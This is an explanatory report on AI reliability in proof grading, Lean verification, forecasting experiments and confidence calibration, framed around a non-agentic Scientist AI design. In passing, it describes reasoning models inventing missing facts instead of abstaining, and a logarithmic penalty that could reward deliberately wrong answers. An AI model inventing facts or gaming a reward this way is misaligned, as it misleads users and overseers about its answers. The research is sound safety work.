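Accuracy also combines two kinds of error with very different consequences. Rejecting a valid proof wastes somebody's work, while accepting an invalid one may lead other people to build on it. The Leiden Declaration, which an international group of mathematicians published in June 2026, lists this danger among the risks of AI. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* summarises it, a proof can look convincing but contain an almost invisible error.

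The chance that an accepted proof is valid depends on the share of valid proofs in the set being graded. If GPT-5 misjudged valid and invalid proofs at the same rate, which is only an assumption, it would accept about 94 of the 105 valid proofs in the test and 20 of the 187 invalid ones. About 82% of the accepted proofs would then be valid. If only one proof in twenty were valid, which could easily happen with attempts at famous open problems, about 30% of the proofs it accepted would be valid. Models also gave yes-or-no answers in the test, so the accuracy figure can't show whether proofs that a model rates as 70% likely to be valid are valid 70% of the time.

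All but one of the models in the study judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. This could matter for the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues expect that a good proof sketch from the Explainer can raise the Predictor's confidence in a conjecture above its direct estimate, but a bad sketch could also raise it if both components miss the same errors.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced IMO-Bench, a set of benchmarks named after the International Mathematical Olympiad. One part tests short answers, another full proofs, and a third the grading of proofs. For most models, getting the short answer right did not guarantee correct reasoning. Scores from the paper's automatic proof grader had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with human experts' scores. That is good enough for comparing models, but a grader that gave every proof one mark too many would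 have a correlation of 1 and still pass some proofs that should fail. The paper keeps human experts as the standard for high-stakes grading.

Research mathematics is harder to grade than competition problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from leading experts. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, after expert feedback OpenAI considered at least five of the attempts likely to be correct, but one that had earlier inspired confidence turned out to be wrong. Ten problems are far too few to measure calibration.

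### Certainty from a proof checker

Mathematicians can avoid relying on a grader's judgment by writing the proof in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics. They state the theorem with exact definitions and supply a proof that leaves nothing for the reader to fill in. A small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules and accepts or rejects the proof. To leave a gap, they must insert a placeholder, and Lean reports that the theorem depends on it.

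The kernel removes almost all of the compounding of doubt from line to line. OpenAI's formal proof about Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations from particle physics, runs to about a million lines of Lean. If a grader gave each line a 99.999% chance of being correct, with independent errors, the whole proof would have about a 0.005% chance of being valid. The kernel applies the same rules to every line, so the length of the proof hardly matters. A bug in the kernel could still let a bad proof through, but the kernel is a small program and a single source of doubt.

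A user who wants to be certain whether a proof is valid doesn't need an agent to judge it, because Lean's kernel has no goals and chooses no actions. The Scientist AI's scaffold could call Lean as it calls any other code and give the Predictor the result as evidence.

Somebody still has to find the formal proof, which can take a lot of computation. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI said its model spent about 88 hours on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. Formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours. The company had formalised all ten of the results it released in August 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding those ten solutions at roughly $2,000, which doesn't appear to include the formalisation.

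Other developers compete to automate this work. A public leaderboard on Lean's website lists Axiom Prover first, with 264 hard formalisation problems solved. A system that reliably finds such proofs is highly agentic by the measure Bengio applied to Go, even though it only writes code. But users don't have to trust that system, because Lean's kernel rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it.

### When Lean checks a different claim

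Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement is the one people care about. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes and the claim is therefore true of all of them. An author who accidentally wrote contradictory conditions into a long theorem could likewise get a valid proof that shows nothing useful.

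The formal proof can also differ from the written one. Anders Hansen and his team at the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution with the accompanying paper and found that they don't correspond. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The result is therefore probably correct, but mathematicians who study the paper are reading an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

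The Yang–Mills result led to a sharper dispute. The official problem, which carries a $1 million prize, has two parts, showing that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and showing that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved the first part, and asked five outside physicists to assess the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they compared the Lean statement with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version.

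The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that OpenAI's model proved the wrong kind of existence. Jaffe and Witten's official description of the problem excludes what it calls weak existence unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory, and the post argues that OpenAI's proof doesn't. Witten has called the result a very important milestone, which is compatible with the objection. Nobody in this argument disputes the million lines of Lean, but the Lean kernel can't settle their disagreement about what the theorem means.

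### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Economist's count of more than 300 solved problems is based on this release. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Most of the proofs came without Lean versions, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the formalised share at about 42% of the main results at the end of November. If each family has one main result, roughly 216 have only a written proof.

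OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after their release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A grader that had treated errors in the three manuscripts as independent would have underestimated the chance that all three would fail.

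The company revised another 14 manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. The revised and withdrawn manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. The true share with errors is probably higher, since few people could have read much of the release by then.

Mathematicians have been slow to confirm the results. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the part of the release without Lean proofs.

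Language models aren't yet an obvious substitute for these readers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, about the release. The model called at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination". We can't tell whether it judged correctly without knowing whether that proof is valid.

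A grader would also need a base rate, which the release doesn't include. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and published the results it considered significant. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems (about 9%) doesn't give a success rate, because OpenAI may have left out correct results it considered minor. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

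Some users need more than certainty that a proof is valid. One of the manuscripts claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to approximate. It has a Lean proof, but Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after the release that apparently no human had yet understood the argument. The verdict is enough for a researcher whose theorem assumes the conjecture, but one who wants to reuse the method needs an explanation, which Lean's kernel doesn't produce.

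### What a 70% verdict can do

A calibrated grader could help a great deal with a backlog of unformalised proofs. Referees could use its estimates to decide what to read first, even when an estimate is too uncertain to settle whether a particular proof is valid. Suppose the grader gives 100 proofs a 70% chance of being valid and another 100 a 95% chance, and referees have time to read 50. If they want to find errors before anyone builds on them, they should read from the first group, where they can expect 15 invalid proofs. They could expect about nine in a random selection from both groups, and only two or three in 50 from the second group. Referees who want sound results to use should start with the second group.

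A calibrated judge can also direct authors to the weakest step of a proof. Suppose that a proof has a 70% chance of being valid and that one lemma has a 25% chance of being wrong. If someone formalises only the lemma and Lean accepts it, the chance that the whole proof is valid rises to 0.70 ÷ 0.75, or about 93%. If the lemma is false, the author learns what to repair. This takes much less work than formalising the whole proof, and it makes a judge useful even when it is unsure about the whole proof but has a fair idea where an error is likely to be.

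When a developer wants to release a system because of a proof that it can't cause some serious harm, a 70% chance that the proof is valid is not enough. There is still a 30% chance that the proof guarantees nothing. If the system would have had a 5% chance of causing the harm without any proof, and a flawed proof doesn't change that figure, the remaining risk is 1.5%, which few people would accept if the harm were a mass poisoning.

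Repeated attempts increase the risk of accepting an invalid proof. A developer under pressure to release might keep generating proofs until one passes. If the grader wrongly accepts 10% of invalid proofs and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of 20 invalid proofs about 88% of the time. Lean's kernel doesn't have this problem, so a safety proof should be formal.

A formal proof would still have to prove the right statement. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that no set of test results can show that a large neural network is safe, and that developers need to enclose it in a guardrail with properties they can prove. He adds that the guardrail must model people and societies as well as physics, because much of the harm an AI system can do happens through people. Someone would have to write "causes no serious harm to people" as a formal statement before Lean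 could check a proof of it, and that looks much harder than stating what it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist.

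## Studies of predicting how experiments will come out

The result of an experiment depends on facts that nobody has measured yet, so a forecast of it can rarely be as certain as a judgment about whether a proof is correct. Researchers test language models by describing an experiment to them and comparing their forecasts with the actual result. A model could recall a result that was in its training data, so most of these studies use results that appeared after the training data ended.

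### Accuracy by field

An early test called BrainBench used recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, paired each abstract with a copy that reported different findings, and asked people and models to pick the original. According to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*, the models were right 81.4% of the time, while 171 neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time.

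A high score on BrainBench doesn't necessarily show skill at forecasting. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) consider the task easy, because even a small model with some extra training on it gets more than 80% right. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text in reverse order also did very well. Some of the score may therefore come from patterns in how neuroscientists write abstracts.

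In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer survey experiments as if it were a representative sample of Americans. They used the difference between its answers under two conditions as the predicted effect. Across 70 experiments, these predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, at least as good as human forecasters. The 2026 *Nature* version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, reports that correlations stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended. But GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of effects, and its correlations were lower in a second set of 15 very large studies.

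Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked models to predict effect sizes directly, using the plans that economists register before a trial. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, without web access. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a rule that always predicts the average effect in the other papers. Vivalt also asked the models to report any results they remembered. They reported none from the papers in the study but some from papers she had excluded because of earlier publicity, so the check catches some leaks. The study includes no human forecasts of the same trials.

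Wen and colleagues gave models descriptions of two AI research ideas, such as two ways to get around a chatbot's safety training, and had them predict which would win on more benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea appeared after the training data of their main model, GPT-4.1, ended. After further training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, and with the help of a program that searched for relevant papers, GPT-4.1 picked the winner 77% of the time. On 45 pairs about language processing, this system was right 64.4% of the time and the majority view of five experts 48.9%, a gap of only seven pairs.

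A stricter test used 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which almost completely rules out leakage. The system got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak.

Forecasts in the natural sciences look much worse. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, without web search, on 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry published after March 2025. The models got 14–26% right, and human experts in the relevant subfields got about 20%. These figures aren't comparable with those from two-way choices, because most questions required a number or a written answer. But they do show that for many real experiments, neither the experts nor the models available at the start of 2026 could predict the results well.

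### Do the surest forecasts come true more often?

A predictor that is usually wrong can still help a laboratory plan if it is more confident when it is right. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking models which of two machine-learning programs would do better on a dataset. AI agents had written the programs during earlier runs, so none of the programs were in the models' training data. The best model chose correctly in 61.5% of 18,438 pairs, and was right more often when it was more confident.

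| Study | Measure of confidence | Better forecasts when surer? |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | How much more surprising one abstract is to the model than the other | Yes |
| Sehwag and colleagues, models | Ratings from 1 to 5 | No |
| Sehwag and colleagues, experts | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Yes |
| Vivalt | Width of a range meant to contain 80% of results | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | A score from 0 to 1 | Yes |
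| Wen and colleagues | None | Not tested |

The models in SciPredict got about 20% of the questions right whether or not they reported being very confident. The experts rated how well each result could be predicted without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. Their overall accuracy was about 20%, so the most predictable group can have contained at most about a fifth of the questions. The experts could therefore identify a small set of experiments whose results they could usually predict, but they got most of the rest wrong.

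The models were also more accurate on the questions that the experts rated as predictable, but the models' own ratings did not show where their accuracy was higher. A laboratory could partly make up for this by asking a person how predictable an experiment is before asking the model for the result.

If a model's accuracy rises with its confidence, that confidence is informative but not necessarily calibrated. Vivalt's study is the clearest test of calibration. For five of her six models, the 80% ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the reported effects, close enough to 80% that chance could explain the difference. For the oldest model, GPT-5.1, the figure was only 65.3%. The better result does not necessarily mean that models have become better at recognising their own errors in general, because Vivalt's models gave numerical ranges for economic trials, while Sehwag and colleagues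 asked for ratings on laboratory science.

### More reasoning or more data

Comparing the gain from longer thinking with the gain from extra data helps show whether the remaining doubt comes mostly from unfinished reasoning or from missing data. The most direct comparison is in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which collected the results of 2,653 experiments on training and running AI models. In one part of the study, Claude Opus 5 ranked 160 untested changes to a small language model's training by how much it expected each to help.

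| Information available to Claude Opus 5 | Reasoning effort | Rank correlation with results |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the set-up only | Lowest | 0.609 |
| Description of the set-up only | Highest | 0.648 |
| Description and results of past experiments | Lowest | 0.892 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order was exactly right. Raising the effort to its maximum added 0.04 to the correlation, while records of past experiments added 0.28. A simple statistical method that does no reasoning and only averages the results of the most similar past experiments reached 0.78, well above Claude Opus 5 without the records. Wang and colleagues also tried 13 models, and the weakest one with records ranked the changes better than the strongest one without them.

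The records came from the same set-up as the changes Claude was ranking, so they were about as relevant as data can be. Records from other set-ups helped less, raising the average correlation across five set-ups from 0.63 to 0.73.

Other studies also found gains from training on past results. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on individual responses from past experiments. On studies outside its training data, its predictions matched the spread of human answers 26% better than before this training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on past research outcomes did at least as well as leading models without that training.

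Wen and colleagues report the largest gain from such training, which raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 52% to 77%, while the reasoning models o1 and o3 stayed close to chance. The gain is weaker evidence of missing data than it looks, because the training pairs came from papers that GPT-4.1 may already have read, and Wen and colleagues think the training partly brought out an ability the model already had. When they trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy was only 48%. But GPT-4.1 had written the examples of reasoning itself, when its forecasts were no better than chance, so this result is weak evidence of what good reasoning could do.

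Looking things up helped only when the model got enough detail. On 600 of the pairs, summaries of whole papers raised the accuracy of the untrained GPT-4.1 from 42% to 53%, while abstracts lowered it to 39%. (Accuracy could fall below 50% because a model that changed its answer when the two ideas swapped places counted as wrong.)

Two results, however, suggest unfinished reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found that a model that reasoned before answering was right 61.3% of the time, compared with 55.9% when it answered directly. A written report on the dataset raised accuracy by a similar amount, from 56.7% to 61.3%. In SciPredict, most models did better when the prompt repeated background facts that they had already shown they knew. They had failed to use those facts without the reminder, which is a form of unfinished reasoning.

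The first stretch of reasoning may help more than the rest. Zheng and colleagues compared some reasoning with none, whereas Wang and colleagues compared a little with a lot. Vivalt compared a lot with slightly more, running her models at a high reasoning setting and at their maximum. Across 11 comparisons, the maximum gave significantly smaller errors in three, significantly larger errors in one, and no clear difference in the other seven.

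For the kinds of experiment in these studies, once a model has done a moderate amount of reasoning, its remaining doubt therefore seems to come more from missing data than from too little reasoning. The evidence is strongest for AI research and more mixed for the natural sciences. When Luo and colleagues trained a model further on the neuroscience literature, it did better on BrainBench than the models without that training, though part of the improvement may have come from learning how neuroscientists write abstracts. In SciPredict, expert-written background raised accuracy by only about three percentage points.

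This partly favors a design like the Scientist AI. A rival that only uses more reasoning time would gain little over it in forecasting, and the Predictor can learn from past results without choosing or running any experiments itself. But someone has to produce those results, and a company whose systems run thousands of experiments, whether or not they also choose the next one, will have more records to learn from.

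### When an even forecast is useful

If only an experiment can remove the doubt, an uncertain forecast can help a laboratory decide which experiment to run. In the simplest case, the experiment has two possible results and either one settles the question for certain. If the forecast gives one of the results a probability of *p*, the average amount the laboratory learns is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

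The information from an experiment can be measured in bits, where one bit is the amount someone learns from seeing how a fair coin landed. An experiment with two possible results gives 1 bit on average when the forecast probability of one result is 50%, 0.47 bits when it is 90% and 0.08 bits when it is 99%. A laboratory that can run only one of several such experiments can expect to learn most from the one with the forecast closest to 50%.

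Real experiments are noisier. The coin toss has a forecast of 50%, but we learn nothing about anything else from its result. The amount a laboratory learns about which of two theories is true equals the uncertainty in the result minus the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew the true theory. The rows below are hypothetical experiments, except for the drug with a 55% chance of working, which is the earlier example. Both theories are equally credible at the start.

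| Experiment | Chance of success under A | Chance of success under B | Forecast | Uncertainty in result (bits) | Learned about the theories (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive test | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The drug | 90% | 20% | 55% | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Search for a rare signal | 30% | 0% | 15% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Weak test | 60% | 40% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

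The search for a rare signal yields almost six times as much information as the weak test, although its forecast is much further from 50%. A laboratory that always chose the experiment with the forecast closest to 50% would choose the wrong one. It needs to know how strongly the theories disagree. The Predictor could provide this by answering the same question twice, once assuming A is true and once assuming B is.

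Vivalt suggests that economists focus on topics where the AI forecasts are uncertain, especially if the answer could change a policy. But in her own results, sampling noise in the reported results accounted for nearly 40% of Astra's average squared error, among the trials with enough information to estimate it. A wide forecast range can therefore mean that the effect is unknown or only that the planned trial is small, so economists who picked the widest ranges might end up with the noisiest trials.

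Wang and colleagues used forecasts to pick the changes most likely to improve an AI model, choosing three candidates from each group of 16. For the small language model in their main comparison, forecasts made without past records had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with the actual results. That was enough to reduce the average loss from missing the best candidate by 79%, compared with picking at random. With past records, the reduction was 95%. Someone choosing experiments this way would pass over one with an even chance of a small gain, even if its result would teach them a lot.

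### Forecasts in place of experiments

When forecasts only guide which experiments a laboratory runs, the results reveal the forecasts' mistakes. This check is lost if forecasts replace the experiments. If a laboratory skipped the experiments that SciPredict's experts called most predictable and relied on the experts' forecasts instead, it would get about one result in five wrong without knowing which ones.

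Errors that hardly matter when GPT-4's predictions are used to choose between options can matter much more when the predictions replace an experiment. If GPT-4 overestimates every effect by the same factor, it still ranks a set of policies correctly, but a government that used its estimates to decide whether each policy was worth the money would approve too many policies. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls replacing human subjects with simulated ones unreliable. *The AI interviewer* reports that another research team used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Interactions matter for predicting whether a treatment that works for one group will work for a different one.

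Researchers can't randomly assign countries to go to war, and they shouldn't release an altered virus to find out how fast it spreads. Vivalt argues that where a trial can't be run, a forecast only has to improve on the guess that officials would otherwise make. That standard is fair when officials have to decide anyway and any of the options could go wrong, but it is too low when they could choose not to do something dangerous. A forecast that gives the altered virus a 50% chance of spreading faster is a very good reason not to make it, even though the forecast can't help researchers choose an experiment.

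Calibration is also hard to check for such forecasts because there are few or no results to compare them with. Developers can only measure calibration on safe experiments and hope that it carries over to dangerous ones. The Scientist AI's guardrail depends on such forecasts.

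## Comparisons of more and less computation per question

Many language models now have a setting that controls how long they reason before answering. Researchers can run one model on the same questions at two settings, so any difference in the results comes from the amount of computation per question. Until LawZero has a Predictor to test this way, these comparisons are the best guide to how much certainty the Predictor could gain by reasoning for longer.

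OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) were early reasoning models. To train such a model, developers give it problems with known answers, let it write out its reasoning, and reward it when the final answer is correct. The models learned to try alternatives, check their work and backtrack, and became much better at mathematics and programming. Developers could now improve a model's answers by using more computation on each question as well as more in training.

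### Where extra effort stops helping

Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* compares one developer's models on an index that combines several benchmarks. Grok 4.7 scores 31 at low effort and 35 at high effort, where the average task takes about twice as long (20.5 minutes instead of 10.3). It also scores 35 at xhigh, the next setting up.

This levelling off could have more than one cause. The tasks that Grok 4.7 still fails may depend on facts it never learned, which further reasoning can't supply. It may also reason for only slightly longer at xhigh than at high. Some of the extra minutes may go on using tools, since the index included three tests of agentic work as of July 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The index measures how well a model does its tasks, so it doesn't show whether the model is better at judging which of its answers are right.

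Accuracy also levels off when models forecast experiments. When Claude Opus 5 ranked changes to a language model's training, raising its effort from lowest to highest improved its rankings far less than giving it records of past experiments. If other hard questions follow this pattern, a non-agentic predictor that reasons for a moderate time would be only slightly less accurate than a system that reasons for much longer.

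### Open problems on a fixed budget

Unsolved mathematical problems fit the pattern less well, because a model may need a lot of computation to make any progress. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures from a website that collects the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model solves a problem by proving or disproving the conjecture in Lean. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark, gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

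At $300 a problem, the full set costs up to $20,400, or about $10,000 for each problem Astra solved. Some failures may come from the requirement for a formal proof, which Epoch AI acknowledges is an extra burden. A model could find a good argument and still run out of money while writing it in Lean.

By late October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions. Epoch counts solutions whether or not AI was involved, so the gap between two and 17 doesn't measure the effect of a larger budget. The other solutions could have come from people, different models or repeated attempts. Epoch also notes that the most impressive results in AI mathematics have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about how they got them.

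OpenAI's own figures are mixed evidence. Its model worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, longer than Epoch's limit, but the ten solutions from August 2026 cost about $200 each, less than Epoch's budget. The $200 figure appears to cover only the successes, so the results may depend more on the choice of problems than on the money spent on each.

A failed attempt also gives almost no evidence about whether the conjecture is true. Suppose a mathematician thinks a conjecture is 70% likely to be true, and a $300 attempt has a 3% chance of settling it if it is true and the same chance if it is false. If the attempt fails, the conjecture is still 70% likely to be true. On problems this hard, extra computation occasionally produces a definite answer and otherwise barely changes the probability.

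### Does reasoning improve calibration?

Accuracy and calibration can change separately, so a model that gets more answers right may still be worse at estimating how likely each answer is to be right. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same models on six sets of trivia and exam questions. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

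The models in most of these pairs differ in their training as well as in how long they reason. One part of the study avoids this problem by forcing a single reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to answer some questions without reasoning.

| Questions | Reasoning | Accuracy | Calibration error | Chance of being surer of a right answer than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 68.9% |
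| TriviaQA | Full | 72.7% | 0.042 | 78.2% |
| NonambigQA | None | 45.7% | 0.359 | 61.8% |
| NonambigQA | Full | 49.1% | 0.195 | 74.9% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by only about three points on each set, but it cut the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 72% on TriviaQA and 46% on NonambigQA. The model also became better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones (last column).

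Yoon and colleagues report a similar improvement when another model, Qwen3, switches from its ordinary mode to its thinking mode. But the paper's scores for Qwen3's thinking mode match those of a third model, QwQ, on every measure, which may be a copying error.

The benefit seems to come from considering alternatives. On one question, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the same correct answer, the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes, at every stage of its reasoning, but its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it ruled him out. The researchers also edited the model's reasoning on TriviaQA to keep only the steps that supported its answer. This apparently made the model overconfident, and its calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.161, slightly worse than with no reasoning.

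Forcing the models to continue after they had finished, by adding the word "Wait", did not reliably improve calibration any further.

### Studies that found the opposite

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested models on 300 statements from reports by the UN's climate panel. The panel's scientists had labelled their confidence in each statement as low, medium, high or very high, and the models had to guess the label. Gemini 2.5 Flash increasingly overestimated the scientists' confidence as its thinking budget grew.

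Access to information improved accuracy much more than thinking did. Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 48.7% of the labels correctly without web search and 89.3% with it. The second figure probably exaggerates the value of evidence, because the reports are public and a search could find the original sentence with its label attached. A better comparison is with a small, older type of language model, which got 53.7% right after the researchers trained it on thousands of other labelled statements. That was more than any of the much larger models got right without search.

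*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models decline to answer questions that have no definite answer. For example, a user might ask how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models often invented the missing fact and calculated a precise answer from it.

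The researchers also varied the thinking budget of one of these models, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Larger budgets made it more accurate on questions that had answers. On questions without answers, it abstained no more often with larger budgets in one set and less often in another. The results for o1's effort setting were mixed.

The models often detected the problem. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not.

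The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they vary different things and measure different kinds of success.

| Study | What changed | What the researchers measured | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | From none to a full chain | Confidence in an answer, compared with how often it was right | Better |
| Yoon and colleagues | From a full chain to a forced longer one | The same | No reliable change |
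| Lacombe and colleagues | From a small budget to a large one | Agreement with experts' confidence labels | Worse |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | From a small budget to a large one | Share of unanswerable questions declined | Same or worse |

The improvement appears when a model goes from no reasoning to some. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve confidence or abstention, and it sometimes made the model overconfident. This matches the levelling off in Grok 4.7's scores, although the studies are all from 2025 and developers have since replaced the models tested.

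The measures also differ in how much they matter for a Scientist AI. Lacombe and colleagues tested only whether a model could reproduce a panel's judgment, not whether statements given high confidence turned out true more often. A model could have read the evidence correctly and still disagreed with the panel. The need to abstain depends on the form of the answer. A Predictor receives a statement such as "the right dose is 50 mg" and returns a probability, so it doesn't have to come up with a dose for the dog. Without the dog's weight, that probability should be low for any particular dose. The scaffold can then show or withhold it.

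### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary reasoning training gives a model no reason to admit doubt. A correct guess earns the same reward as a correct answer that the model is sure of, and declining to answer earns nothing, the same as being wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that the model also has to state its confidence, $q$, and loses points according to the Brier score. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

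$$R = c-(q-c)^2.$$

Suppose the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being correct. Its average reward is then

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2,$$

which is highest when $q=p$. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average if it states 60% and only 0.20 if it claims to be certain. With honest confidence the average reward is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

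Some penalties for bad confidence lack this second property. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, could reward a model for giving wrong answers on purpose. A model with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average by answering honestly, but zero by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

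Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, both ways on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other subjects | Calibration error on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
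| Before either training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy and made the model's confidence more informative. With the reward, the model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 69% of the time. After ordinary training, it was equally likely to be more confident in either.

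The overconfidence of reasoning models therefore seems to come largely from the reward, which developers can change. But on unfamiliar subjects, the better model's confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points. Hard scientific questions are often unfamiliar, so a predictor that is well calibrated on its training questions could still be badly calibrated on them.

### How the Explainer deepens an answer

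The Scientist AI can use more computation on a question by calling the Explainer. The Predictor estimates how likely the Explainer's intermediate statements are to be true, and how likely the original claim is if they are true and if they are false. The system then averages the results.

Suppose a mathematician asks whether a claim is true, and the Explainer proposes a lemma. The Predictor gives the lemma a 90% chance of being true. It gives the claim a 95% chance if the lemma is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The averaged answer is

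$$0.90\times0.95+0.10\times0.20=0.875,$$

or 87.5%.

This calculation improves the answer only if the Predictor's direct answer was inconsistent with these three numbers. If the direct answer was already 87.5%, the calculation returns the same figure. If the direct answer was 60%, then either it or at least one of the three numbers must be wrong, and replacing 60% with 87.5% helps if the judgments about the lemma are more reliable than the direct one. That is plausible when the lemma is an easier question, because a single pass can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence.

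But the judgment about the lemma could also be wrong. If the lemma deserved only a 60% chance, the averaged answer would be 65%, so the direct answer of 60% would be off by five points and the Explainer's 87.5% by 22.5. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth, so it can't correct an error that the Predictor makes in every judgment.

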